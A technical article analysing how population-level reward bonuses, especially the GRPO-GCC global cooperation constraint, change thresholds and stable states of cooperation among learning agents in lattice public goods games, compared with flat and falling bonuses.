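# Population-level reward signals and cooperation in multi-agent learning

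## Public goods dilemmas, learning agents and shared signals

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, many programs, called agents, learn by trial and error at the same time, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. A population-level reward signal is a single number computed over all the agents, such as the share now cooperating, that changes the reward each agent receives. Designers use such signals when agents that each pursue their own reward reach an outcome that is bad for all of them. The best-known recent example is the global cooperation constraint in *GRPO-GCC* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which gives cooperators a bonus that is largest when half the population cooperates. Other designs use the stock of a shared resource or total demand. For all of these designs, it matters whether the population can still get stuck with nobody cooperating, and whether cooperation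 lasts once most agents cooperate.

### The public goods game

The standard model of the problem is the public goods game. Each of five players either contributes one unit to a common pool (cooperates) or contributes nothing (defects). An experimenter multiplies the pool by a number r, the enhancement factor, and divides the result equally among all five, including the defectors.

When r = 4, one contributed unit grows to 4, and each of the five players receives 0.8. The contributor therefore loses 0.2, whatever the other four do. Yet if all five contribute, each ends up with 3. If one of them then stops contributing, everyone's share of the pool is 3.2. The defector keeps all of that, while the other four are left with 2.2 after their contribution. If all five withhold their contributions for the same reason, each gets zero.

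*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) considers a group of n players who can each contribute an amount c. It gives the net cost of contributing as c(1 − r/n) and the benefit to each player when all contribute as c(r − 1). Both are positive when r lies between 1 and n, so each player does better by not contributing, even though everyone is better off when all contribute than when none do.

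People start out more generous than this arithmetic suggests. According to the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), players in one-shot games contribute on average around half of what they have. When the game repeats, contributions fall over time in almost every country studied. Many players will cooperate with cooperators, but they can't withhold contributions from defectors alone, so they stop contributing altogether.

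### The same game on a grid

Much of the research on learning agents puts the game on a lattice. Yang and colleagues use a grid of 200 by 200 agents whose edges wrap around, so every agent has four neighbours. Each group consists of an agent and its four neighbours, so every agent belongs to five overlapping groups, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. An agent contributes to all five pools or to none.

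A cooperating agent contributes 5 units, one to each of its groups. Each unit returns r/5 to the agent, so it gets r back in total. The payoff gap, meaning what an agent earns by cooperating minus what it earns by defecting, is therefore r − 5. The neighbours' choices don't affect the gap because they add the same amount to both payoffs. At r = 4 the gap is −1, although each agent would earn 15 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected.

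This gap compares one agent's two options while its neighbours' choices stay fixed. Agents that copy successful neighbours respond instead to how much cooperators and defectors earn at different places on the grid. Cooperators in a cluster share pools with other cooperators, so they can out-earn defectors even when r is below 5. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* reports that under imitation on the lattice, cooperators survive above r = 3.74 and take over above r = 5.49, whereas in a well-mixed population, with no grid, the threshold is the group size. Agents that learn from their own rewards ought to follow r − 5 instead. They did so at least in the sensitivity tests that Yang and colleagues ran with no bonus, where cooperation was 0% below r = 5 and 100% above it.

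### Agents that learn

A reward is the number an agent receives after acting. An agent's policy is its decision rule, usually a probability for each action in each situation. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) contrast reinforcement learning, where an agent revises its policy based on its own results, with imitation, where it copies a neighbour who earns more.

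In independent learning, each agent updates its own policy and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is accurate only when the other agents' policies are fixed, and fails when they are learning too. Because the population changes as its agents learn, an analysis has to track the whole population over time rather than only work out the best response to its current policies.

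The simplest tool for this is replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary biology. A strategy spreads at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the population's average payoff. Let g be the cooperation rate, the fraction of all agents now cooperating. Since the average is a mix of cooperators' and defectors' payoffs in proportions g and 1 − g, cooperators beat it by (1 − g) times the payoff gap. Multiplying by the share of cooperators gives the equation:

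rate of change of g = g(1 − g) × payoff gap

The payoff gap fixes the direction of travel. The factor g(1 − g) only affects the speed, and it is zero at both ends because a population with one strategy has nothing to select between. (The same product appears in the global cooperation constraint, where it has a different job: it sets the size of a bonus.)

Replicator dynamics, which model reproduction, can also describe how software agents learn. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) credits Börgers and Sarin with showing that a simple reinforcement rule becomes replicator dynamics in the limit of continuous time. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) explains that a population with a mix of types corresponds to one learner with a mix of action probabilities. The policy-gradient methods in the lattice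 experiments shift a policy directly toward actions that earn higher rewards. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes out their update and shows that it has a similar form.

The equation leaves out the grid, random noise and exploration. Exploration matters most at the extremes, where all or none of the agents cooperate. Under replicator dynamics, a population with no cooperators stays that way even if cooperating would earn more reward, because there are no cooperators to reproduce. Learning agents that occasionally try the other action would discover the higher reward. It is therefore more useful to know whether a population returns to g = 0 after a few agents try cooperating than whether it can stay there when none do.

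### Stable states, thresholds and basins

A stable state is a cooperation rate to which the population returns after a small disturbance. In the plain lattice game at r = 4, the gap is −1 at every cooperation rate, so universal defection is stable, and a population that starts at any rate below full cooperation moves toward it.

Suppose instead that cooperating earns a higher payoff than defecting only when the fraction of cooperators, g, is above 0.3. Below this threshold cooperation rate, the gap is negative and the population moves toward universal defection. Above it, the gap is positive and the population moves toward universal cooperation. Both end states are stable, and populations that start at 0.29 and 0.31 end up at opposite ones. The set of starting points that lead to an end state is its basin of attraction, so the basin of universal defection is everything below 0.3 and the basin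 of universal cooperation is everything above it. If the gap turned negative again above 0.9, populations that start above 0.3 would settle at a stable mixture with one defector in ten.

Barfuss and colleagues give an example in which two learning agents play a public goods game in an environment that may collapse, and defecting makes collapse more likely. When the agents give little weight to future rewards, they always end in defection. When they give a lot of weight to the future, they always end in cooperation. In between, both outcomes are stable, and the agents' starting policies determine which one they reach. Near the boundary between starting policies that lead to cooperation and those that lead to defection, a tiny difference in one agent's initial willingness to cooperate determines the outcome. Two runs that started near this boundary seemed to have converged after about 180 steps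 and stayed there for over 200 more before reaching very different outcomes, so a flat training curve is weaker evidence of stability than it appears.

### Why both extremes have a bad name

Universal defection is stable but leaves every agent with a low payoff. Universal cooperation gives the highest total payoff the game offers, but it is unstable while the payoff gap is negative, because any agent that switches to defecting does better than before and others have reason to follow. If agents did better by cooperating even when everyone else cooperated, universal cooperation would be stable and have few drawbacks.

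In repeated games, cooperation can also break down more slowly. When the same two players meet many times, a strategy can depend on what happened before. Always-defect and always-cooperate ignore the past, and a player who always cooperates is called an unconditional cooperator. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied finite populations of these three strategies with occasional mutation and found that the population cycles from always-defect to tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and back.

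*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) uses payoffs per round of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

- Among defectors, tit-for-tat players lose out only in the first round and then earn 1 like everybody else. When they meet each other they earn 3, so they can spread. The edge is small at the start. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, a single tit-for-tat player in a population of 100 takes over with probability 0.013, against 0.01 for pure luck.
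- Once tit-for-tat is common, unconditional cooperators earn just as much and can multiply by chance. They may even do better. One accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players starts a string of retaliation, which unconditional cooperators never get into, and they also avoid whatever it costs to keep track of the other player's moves.
- With few tit-for-tat players left to retaliate, a defector earns 5 against each unconditional cooperator, and defection sweeps back in.

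Imhof and colleagues found that the population can spend nearly all of its time at tit-for-tat, so cooperation can be common even if the population cycles through defection. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) argue that the choice of strategies tilts the model toward cooperation because two of the three cooperate. Adding the missing rules that respond to the other player's last move lowers cooperation somewhat. They also note that the 2005 model lowers tit-for-tat's payoff to account for its complexity, which lets unconditional cooperators overtake it instead of increasing only by drift.

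The cycle is a hazard, but it does not arise under every way of learning. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 agents that each made small changes to their own strategy in whichever direction most improved their payoff. When all the agents learned at the same rate, the whole population ended at always-defect, but when the rates varied, it reached generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections, and stayed there.

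It also shows why a state and a strategy need separate names. Universal cooperation is a state of the population, g = 1, while always-cooperate is a rule that one agent follows. If no one makes mistakes, a population of tit-for-tat players and a population of unconditional cooperators both have a cooperation rate of exactly 1, yet a defector does badly in the first and very well in the second. Any signal computed from g alone has the same value in both. The *GRPO-GCC* abstract conflates state and strategy when it promises to prevent "collapse into either universal defection or unconditional cooperation", since the formula meant to do this contains the cooperation rate but not the agents' rules.

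### Three places for a shared figure

A learning system can use a population-wide measure as an observation for the agents, as a modifier of their reward, or as a constraint on the optimisation. These uses have quite different effects, and the papers often combine them.

The mildest use of a shared signal is to let agents observe it. In *LMFPPO-UBP* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), every agent on the lattice sees its own last choice, how many of its neighbours cooperated, the neighbours' average and the global cooperation rate. This lets a policy respond to the state of the population, but it doesn't change the payoff gap between cooperating and defecting, which is still r − 5. Without added penalties, cooperation took hold only near r = 5, or about 4.5 with very strong exploration.

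A figure is a population-level signal in the strict sense if it changes the reward and thereby alters the gap. The global cooperation constraint is one such signal. It increases cooperators' payoffs by an amount that depends on g, but despite its name, it doesn't forbid any action or set a minimum level of cooperation.

*TUC-PPO* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a true constraint. Training maximises reward subject to the condition that a measure of team payoff, averaged over the agents, reaches at least 0.5. This is enforced by a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on the shortfall in the training objective. The weight keeps growing while the average is below the target, and the penalty is zero once the average meets it. The method also blends the team payoff into each agent's own reward and lets agents observe the global cooperation rate, so an improvement can't be attributed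 to the constraint alone.

### Who pays for the bonus

A paid bonus costs someone resources. Subsidies are the familiar example, and penalties have the same issue: in the punishment game that García and Traulsen describe, a player must give up something of its own to fine a defector, which leaves room for others to cooperate and let somebody else do the punishing. An internal bonus exists only in the reward used to train an agent, and no one has to fund it. The same goes for internal penalties. In *LMFPPO-UBP*, a defector loses half a unit of reward for each cooperating neighbour, and the cooperators lose nothing. The paper presents this as an institutional rule, but no institution in the model bears any cost, so it works as an internal penalty. (It is also a local one, since it counts four neighbours and not the whole population.)

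On the lattice at r = 4, a flat bonus of slightly more than 1 per cooperator would make cooperating the better choice. For 40,000 cooperators, that comes to a little over 40,000 units a round. Universal cooperation produces 600,000, which could fund the bonus if someone could collect the units needed. An internal bonus would need no funding, but a fair measure of how well the agents are doing would have to count only the original payoffs. An internal bonus also reaches only those agents whose training the designer controls.

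## How a bonus that peaks at intermediate cooperation changes the game

To apply the global cooperation constraint, Yang and colleagues start from an agent's total payoff across its five groups. For a defector, that payoff is the reward. For a cooperator, they multiply it by

1 + ρg(1 − g)

Here g is the cooperation rate of the whole grid, and ρ is the incentive strength, a constant equal to 1 in the main experiments. The product g(1 − g) is zero when nobody cooperates, peaks at 0.25 when half the population does, and returns to zero when everybody does. At ρ = 1, a cooperator therefore gets at most 25% on top of the game's payoff, and 9% when g is 0.1 or 0.9.

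The percentage bonus is the same at cooperation rates equally far above and below one half, but it adds more payoff at the higher rate because cooperators earn more when they are common. At r = 4, the average cooperator earns 0.6 when g is 0.1 and 13.4 when g is 0.9, so the same 9% bonus adds 0.05 in the first case and 1.21 in the second. The payoff added is largest when about two thirds of the population cooperates.

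Yang and colleagues argue that a bonus peaking at intermediate cooperation keeps the population away from both extremes. Whether it does depends on the payoff gap, which they do not calculate but which can be derived from their formula.

### The payoff gap

Suppose the population is well mixed. An agent's five groups contain twenty places besides its own, and each holds a cooperator with probability g. Every cooperator in one of those places adds r/5 to the agent's payoff, so a defector earns 4rg on average. A cooperator earns r − 5 more than that, which comes to r(1 + 4g) − 5. Multiplying the cooperator's payoff by the factor above and subtracting the defector's gives:

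payoff gap = r − 5 + ρg(1 − g)[r(1 + 4g) − 5]

The r − 5 at the front is the gap in the plain game. Everything after it is the bonus.

Take r = 3.6 and ρ = 1, where the plain gap is −1.4.

- With a fifth of the population cooperating, a cooperator earns 1.48 before the bonus and 1.72 after it. A defector earns 2.88, so defecting is better by 1.16.
- At one half, the bonus lifts a cooperator from 5.8 to 7.25, just above the defector's 7.2.
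- At nine tenths, a cooperator gets 12.60 and a defector 12.96, so defecting is better again.

The payoff to cooperating minus the payoff to defecting is negative when cooperation is low, positive in the middle range, and negative again when cooperation is high. Cooperation therefore rises in a population in the middle range and falls in one near either end.

On the grid, these are averages over agents in very different surroundings. The signal is global, but it multiplies a payoff that depends on the agents nearby. At r = 3.6 and g = 0.5, an agent whose twenty places all hold cooperators gains 1.85 by cooperating. An agent surrounded by defectors loses 1.75 by cooperating, more than it would without the bonus. The rule therefore strengthens an agent's incentive to do what its neighbours already do. The well-mixed calculation works well when cooperators are scattered over the grid but poorly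 when they sit in large blocks.

### Where the population settles

Setting the gap to zero gives the threshold cooperation rate and the cooperative stable state. At ρ = 1 they are:

| r | Threshold cooperation rate | Cooperative stable state |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | none | none |
| 3.5 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 3.6 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 4.0 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| above 5 | none | 1 |

No other stable state can lie between these. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) writes a polynomial gap in Bernstein form, where the gap can cross zero at most as many times as the sequence of coefficients changes sign. For the global cooperation constraint at r = 3.6 and ρ = 1, the four coefficients are −1.4, −1.87, 2.93 and −1.4. The sign changes twice, so the gap has at most two zeros. For any r below 5, only the third coefficient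 can be positive, so the limit of two zeros holds at every incentive strength.

The cooperative state first appears at r of about 3.36, at a cooperation rate of about 0.69. That doesn't mean a population will find it. Learning agents often start out roughly undecided, with g near one half, and at g = 0.5 the gap is positive only if

r > (20 + 5ρ)/(4 + 3ρ)

At ρ = 1 this is 25/7, or about 3.57, which is close to the r = 3.6 at which cooperation took hold in most of Yang and colleagues' lattice comparisons. For r between 3.36 and 3.57, a stable cooperative state exists, but a population that starts at one half moves to universal defection instead.

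When r is just above 3.57, a population that starts with half its agents cooperating is barely above the threshold. At r = 3.6, for example, the threshold is 0.486, little more than one percentage point below one half. If 400 agents each chose their first action by tossing a coin, fewer than 48.6% would cooperate in nearly three runs out of ten. With 40,000 agents, this would almost never happen. Tests with small populations could therefore misrepresent how reliable the rule is near r = 3.57.

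A larger ρ lowers the threshold and raises the stable state. At r = 3.6, no cooperative state exists until ρ reaches about 0.77. At ρ = 2 the threshold is 0.32 and the stable state is 0.94, and at ρ = 10 they are 0.17 and 0.99. The minimum r needed for cooperation to rise from one half falls from 5 with no bonus to 3 at ρ = 2 and about 2.06 at ρ = 10. It can never fall below 5/3, however large ρ is, because below that value the average cooperator in a half-cooperating population has a negative payoff, and multiplying it by more than 1 makes it more negative.

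The two stable states also make a collapse hard to undo. If r declines slowly in a population that has settled at 0.92 with r = 4, cooperation falls gradually, to 0.85 at r = 3.6 and 0.81 at r = 3.5. Once r drops below 3.36, the cooperative state disappears and cooperation falls to zero. Restoring r to 4 does not bring it back, because the population is now far below the threshold of 0.34. Recovery requires either raising r above 5 or getting about a third of the agents to cooperate at once by some other means.

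### Universal defection remains stable

At g = 0 the bonus is zero and the gap is r − 5, which is negative for every r below 5, whatever the value of ρ. Peña and colleagues show that the state with no cooperators is stable exactly when the gap is negative just above zero. Because the gap is continuous, it is also negative just above zero for these values of r, so the state is stable. The claim that the rule prevents collapse into universal defection is therefore wrong as a statement about the game's payoffs.

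When cooperation is near zero, the rule works against it. A lone cooperator among defectors has a negative payoff, and the multiplier enlarges the loss. At r = 3.6 and g = 0.05, a cooperator earns −0.68 and a defector 0.72, a gap of −1.40. The gap widens to −1.43 with ρ = 1 and to −1.72 with ρ = 10. A designer who raised ρ to help a population stuck at low cooperation would therefore strengthen the incentive to defect.

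The multiplier helps only when the average cooperator's payoff is positive, which requires g to be above (5 − r)/(4r). The threshold therefore cannot fall below about 0.10 at r = 3.6, 0.06 at r = 4 or 0.02 at r = 4.6, however strong the incentive is.

The rule shrinks the basin of universal defection. With no bonus and r below 5, every population that starts short of full cooperation ends in defection. At r = 4.6 and ρ = 1, only those that start with a cooperator fraction below 0.17 do. If "prevents collapse" means that a population with many cooperators won't lose them, the calculation supports it over a wide range of r, but it doesn't suggest that the rule can rescue a population that has none.

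Occasional exploration isn't enough to change this. If each agent in a defecting population tries cooperating 5% of the time, g stays around 0.05, which is below the threshold in every row of the table that has one. The agents learn that cooperating earns less reward and keep defecting. Yang and colleagues did see cooperation emerge on a grid initially filled with defectors, so something other than the payoffs near g = 0 must have carried those agents past the threshold. It may have been their initial policies, since an untrained network may cooperate about half the time whatever the grid looks like.

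### Universal cooperation below and above r = 5

At g = 1 the bonus is also zero and the gap is again r − 5. Universal cooperation is therefore unstable below r = 5, and a population close to it drifts down to the mixed state. Universal cooperation is just as unstable in the plain game, so this instability doesn't support the claim that the rule prevents it. The bonus makes the population more cooperative everywhere near g = 1 and prevents a fall from near-universal cooperation to zero. At r = 4, for example, the decline stops at 0.92.

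Above r = 5, cooperating gives the higher payoff even without a bonus. Both parts of the gap are positive at every rate between zero and one, so the population goes to universal cooperation. At r = 5 exactly, the gap is 20ρg²(1 − g), which is also positive between those extremes, so the outcome is the same. Yang and colleagues' runs reached 100% cooperation from r = 5 upward. The rule cannot prevent universal cooperation there because the bonus only adds to a payoff that is already positive.

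It's also unclear why a designer would want to prevent universal cooperation. In their conclusion, Yang and colleagues call both universal defection and "unconditional cooperation" "fragile equilibria". But under the rule with r below 5, universal defection withstands small disturbances at any ρ. Universal cooperation is fragile only because the bonus vanishes as g approaches 1. A bonus that stayed above 5 − r all the way to g = 1 would make it stable.

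At r = 3.6, the mixed state sits at g ≈ 0.85, where cooperators and defectors receive the same training reward, about 12.2. In the game's own payoffs, however, defectors earn 12.2 and cooperators 10.8. Judging the outcome by training rewards would therefore miss that a minority of agents is free-riding on the cooperators.

### Flat and falling bonuses

A flat bonus of b per cooperator changes the gap to r − 5 + b, so at r = 3.6 any b above 1.4 gives cooperating a higher payoff than defecting at every cooperation rate. Universal cooperation is then the only stable state, and a population of defectors moves away from universal defection as soon as a few agents explore. This design needs no population-level signal, but the designer has to know r or a lower limit for it. If b is 1.5 and r turns out to be 3.4, the gap is −0.1 at every rate and the whole population defects.

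The bonus has to exceed 1.4 by a margin that depends on how noisily the agents respond to payoffs. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, give a formula for finite populations in which agents copy one another with a probability that depends on the difference in payoffs. Under their formula, in a population of 100 with moderately sensitive copying (a selection intensity of 1), the reward needs to be only about 0.02 above the level that cancels the cooperators' disadvantage to produce cooperation 90% of the time. This margin shrinks as the population grows.

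A falling bonus is largest when cooperators are rare. The simplest version pays each cooperator b(1 − g), which gives a gap of r − 5 + b(1 − g). If b is greater than 5 − r, the gap is positive at g = 0, falls steadily, and crosses zero once, at

g = 1 − (5 − r)/b

Cooperation rises below this rate and falls above it, so the mixture is stable and the population reaches it from either side, with no threshold or trap. At r = 3.6, b = 2.8 gives a stable rate of one half and b = 14 gives 0.9. As long as r is below 5, the mixture never quite reaches universal cooperation, so this bonus does what Yang and colleagues wanted at both ends of the cooperation range.

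Some institutional schemes use a cruder version, rewarding cooperators only while their number is below a cut-off. Duong, Durbac and Han (2024) analyse such a scheme in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*. If the reward exceeds 5 − r, the gap is positive below the cut-off and negative above it, so a large population should hover around the cut-off. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, simulate a scheme of this kind with 10,000 agents who play a prisoner's dilemma on a grid and copy their most successful neighbours. They present cases with cut-offs at 90% of the population or more, chosen because cooperation then settles at around 90% or higher. This result fits the calculation, although the game and the way agents learn are different.

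All of these patterns also arise in games that nobody has modified. Peña and colleagues work through public goods whose benefit depends on the number of contributors in different ways:

- If one volunteer is enough to provide the good, contributing is worth most when nobody else does. When the benefit exceeds a lone volunteer's cost, the result is a single stable mixture, as with a falling bonus.
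- If the good requires several contributors but not the whole group, universal defection is stable. A second, mixed stable state exists when contributing is cheap enough, and a threshold separates the two, as under the global cooperation constraint.

The hump in that last kind of game arises because a contribution matters only if it brings the number of contributors up to the threshold. Suppose a group of five needs three contributors. One agent's choice makes a difference only when exactly two of the other four contribute. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* shows that the chance of this is zero when nobody or everybody contributes, and gives the contribution rate at which it peaks. For three out of five, that rate is one half, where the chance is 37.5%. Nobody gains by being the only contributor, so the group has trouble getting started.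 The global cooperation constraint creates the same problem by setting its bonus to zero at g = 0, even though the designer was free to choose any shape for the bonus.

### Payouts and output

The reason to shrink a bonus at high cooperation is to save money. Comparing the designs at r = 3.6, once the population has settled, shows how much it saves. Payout is the total bonus divided by the number of agents, including defectors. Output is the average payoff from the game, excluding the bonus. It equals 5g(r − 1) because each cooperator turns 5 units into 5r.

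| Bonus per cooperator | Final cooperation rate | Payout per agent | Output per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global cooperation constraint, ρ = 1 | 0.85 from above 0.49, otherwise 0 | 1.19, or 0 | 11.0, or 0 |
| Flat, just above 1.4 | 1 from any start | 1.4 | 13.0 |
| 2.8(1 − g) | 0.50 from any start | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| 9.14(1 − g) | 0.85 from any start | 1.19 | 11.0 |

("Any start" assumes that agents explore a little, so that a population of defectors isn't frozen.)

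At a stable mixture the gap is zero, so the bonus per cooperator must equal 5 − r, whatever formula produces it. With r = 3.6, every design in the table gives each cooperator 1.4 once the population settles in a cooperative state, apart from the small margin on the flat bonus. A design has a lower total payout only because fewer agents cooperate.

Moving from the flat bonus to the global cooperation constraint is therefore not worthwhile here, because it saves about 0.21 per agent and loses about 2.0 in output, more than nine times as much. The falling bonus with b = 9.14 settles at the same cooperation rate as the global cooperation constraint, with the same payout and output, and it reaches that rate from universal defection too.

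The falling bonus costs more while cooperation is rising. It pays 9.14 to the first cooperators, and its payout peaks at about 2.3 per agent when half the population cooperates, whereas the global cooperation constraint never pays more than about 1.32 per agent over the same course. An institution with a tight limit on spending per round might therefore prefer the global cooperation constraint, provided it could be sure of starting above the threshold. The falling bonus is more robust to a mistaken estimate of r. If r is really 3.3, the falling bonus still holds cooperation at 0.81, while the population ends in defection under the global cooperation constraint at ρ = 1 or a flat bonus of 1.5.

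Whether payouts matter depends on who provides them. Nguyen and colleagues measure social welfare as the population's total payoff, including bonuses, minus what the institution spends. If every unit spent reaches a cooperator, the payout cancels out and welfare equals output. Universal cooperation is then best, at 13 per agent against 11. If half of each unit is lost on the way, delivering 1.4 costs 2.8, but welfare per agent is still higher under the flat bonus, at 11.6 against 9.8 under the global cooperation constraint. In their finite-population model, they prove that the reward that maximises welfare is either zero or close to a simple target. In their 2025 analysis of lossy rewards, they find that target by starting from the reward that exactly cancels a cooperator's disadvantage, which corresponds to 5 − r here.

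Yang and colleagues' bonus is internal, so tapering it near g = 1 saves no payout. The designs can be compared only on output, and the taper lowers output. With the taper, a population at the mixed state still depends on an artificial bonus of 5 − r per cooperator. If the designer removed the bonus and the agents kept learning, the gap would return to −1.4 at every rate and cooperation would collapse under any of these designs.

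### Adding a constant to every payoff

Game theorists usually treat the zero point of payoffs as arbitrary. *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (2013) notes that ordinary replicator dynamics follow the same path if one adds a constant to every payoff or multiplies them all by the same positive number. The added constant drops out because the equation depends on differences between payoffs.

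Under the global cooperation constraint, adding the same amount to every agent's payoff changes the game. If every agent receives an extra k units before the multiplier applies, a defector gains k and a cooperator gains k[1 + ρg(1 − g)], so the gap between them changes by kρg(1 − g). Suppose each agent starts the round with 5 units, as players in laboratory experiments often start with some money to contribute. An agent has these units whether it cooperates or not, yet at r = 3.6 and ρ = 1 they lower the threshold from 0.49 to 0.26 and raise the cooperative state from 0.85 to 0.91. If the designer instead charges every agent 3 units a round, the cooperative state disappears and every population that starts short of full cooperation ends in defection.

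A value such as ρ = 1 is hard to interpret without knowing which payoff counts as zero. Two laboratories could correctly implement the same public goods game and the same formula, differ only in whether they count the initial endowment as part of the payoff, and report that cooperation begins at different values of r. At g = 0 the added term is zero, so universal defection remains stable for any choice of constant.

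A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single player gains by switching. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) considers rules that alter each player's payoff outcome by outcome, and proves that only one family of them preserves the equilibria of every game. Rules in that family multiply all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number and may add amounts that depend only on what the other players do. A multiplier that applies only to cooperators is outside this family. That is not a defect in itself, because a designer who wants more cooperation has to change the incentives. But although adding a constant to every payoff in the original game leaves its equilibria unchanged, doing so may change the equilibria of the altered game.

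Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, studied a similar problem on networks where some agents have many more neighbours than others and each adds up its payoffs from all of them. Adding a constant to each interaction's payoff then favours the well-connected agents, who collect it more often, and this affects which strategies spread. Luthi and colleagues proposed a different way of calculating payoffs that removes the effect. On Yang and colleagues' grid every agent has four neighbours, so this problem doesn't arise, and the sensitivity comes from the multiplier alone.

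Adding the bonus to the payoffs, instead of multiplying them by it, fixes this problem. With r = 3.6 and a bonus of 8g(1 − g) for each cooperator, the gap is −1.4 + 8g(1 − g), and adding a constant to all payoffs doesn't change it. The threshold is then g = 0.23 and the stable state is g = 0.77. The added bonus also no longer enlarges the first cooperators' losses, but it still gives them almost nothing, so universal defection remains stable.

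### When one agent can move the signal

The formula for the gap treats g as fixed when an agent chooses, but an agent that switches to cooperating raises g by one over the population size, which changes its own multiplier. In a population of ten defectors with r = 3.6 and ρ = 1, the first agent to cooperate raises g to 0.1. This makes its payoff −1.53 instead of −1.4, so universal defection is still an equilibrium. The same population also has an equilibrium with eight cooperators and two defectors, where a cooperator would lose about 0.17 by defecting and a defector would lose about 0.37 by cooperating.

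Imitation adds a separate effect in small populations. An agent that imitates others compares cooperators with defectors. In a finite population, a cooperator meets slightly fewer cooperators than a defector does because it can't meet itself. By Nguyen and colleagues' formula, cooperators' disadvantage at r = 3.6 is about 1.55 in a population of 100 and 1.40 in a very large one. A flat bonus for imitators would have to cover the difference.

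With 40,000 agents, both effects are tiny. One agent's choice moves g by 0.000025, which at ρ = 1 and r = 3.6 changes its own reward by less than 0.0004.

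## How the changed reward enters the learning update

The payoff gap determines which action earns more, but it affects behaviour only through the rule that adjusts the agents' policies. Yang and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath project introduced to improve the reasoning of language models. For a language model, GRPO samples several answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the average. On the lattice, an agent's situation replaces the question, and its possible actions replace the answers. The "group" is this set of samples for a single agent, not the five players who share a pool.

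### One training step on the lattice

The following example works through one step for a single agent, with r = 3.6 and ρ = 1. Half the grid cooperates, and cooperators fill ten of the twenty other places in the agent's groups.

1. The policy network receives the agent's situation and outputs a probability of cooperating. Yang and colleagues describe the input as the local configuration around the agent, although their equations condition the policy on the whole grid.
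2. The algorithm samples eight candidate actions from that policy. Suppose three are "cooperate" and five are "defect".
3. The simulator computes what each candidate would earn against the neighbours' current actions, including the bonus. Each "cooperate" gets 7.25 and each "defect" gets 7.2.
4. The algorithm subtracts the mean of the eight rewards (7.219) and divides by their standard deviation (0.024). The result is the advantage, which is +1.29 for each "cooperate" and −0.77 for each "defect".
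5. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It makes three such updates from the same eight candidates.
6. After all the agents have had their turn, the grid moves to its next state.

Clipping and a penalty limit the updates in step 5. Once the new policy makes a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as the policy that produced the samples did, or a bad action less than 0.8 times as likely, clipping prevents further change in that direction from increasing the objective. The penalty, which has a weight of 0.04, is on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and a reference policy, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ.

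Yang and colleagues' published algorithm replaces the reference with the current policy at the end of every epoch (one pass through the agents), although they call the reference "frozen". The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves within an epoch, but doesn't keep pulling the agents back toward one fixed policy for the whole run, as a frozen reference would. At the first of the three updates, the penalty has no effect because the policy and the reference are still identical.

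If the reference had stayed frozen, it would hardly have helped a defecting population. If the reference cooperated half the time and defecting earned more reward, a penalty with a weight of 0.04 would balance the push toward defection only once the probability of cooperating had fallen below 10⁻²⁸.

### Policy gradient without normalisation

Without the division by the standard deviation, the update rule is simpler and can be compared with GRPO. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives the average update of a basic policy-gradient rule for agents with two actions. The policy keeps a score for each action, and the probability of cooperating, p, depends on the difference between the scores.

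- **From rewards to scores.** With probability p the agent cooperates, and the rule raises the cooperation score by (1 − p) times the reward. With probability 1 − p it defects, and the rule lowers the cooperation score by p times the reward. On average the score changes by αp(1 − p) times the payoff gap, where α is the learning rate. The defection score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.
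- **From scores to probabilities.** The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, changes p by p(1 − p) times the change in the difference between the scores. That difference changes by twice the amount above.

Multiplying the two gives:

change in p = 2α × p²(1 − p)² × payoff gap

This is zero when p is 0, p is 1 or the gap is zero, as in the replicator equation. If a large population shares one policy and everyone cooperates with probability p, then g is approximately p, so the thresholds and stable states from the payoff calculation carry over.

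Policy gradient learns much more slowly than replicator dynamics when p is near 0 or 1, because its update contains the factor p(1 − p) twice instead of once. For the same reward gap, replicator dynamics move about 25 times more slowly at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5, and policy gradient moves about 640 times more slowly. If cooperating always earns a fixed amount more reward than defecting, p takes 1.5 times as long to reach one half from 0.001 as from 0.01 under replicator dynamics, and more than nine times as long under policy gradient. A designer who introduces a good incentive after the agents have learned to defect could easily conclude that it has failed, because cooperation would increase very slowly at first.

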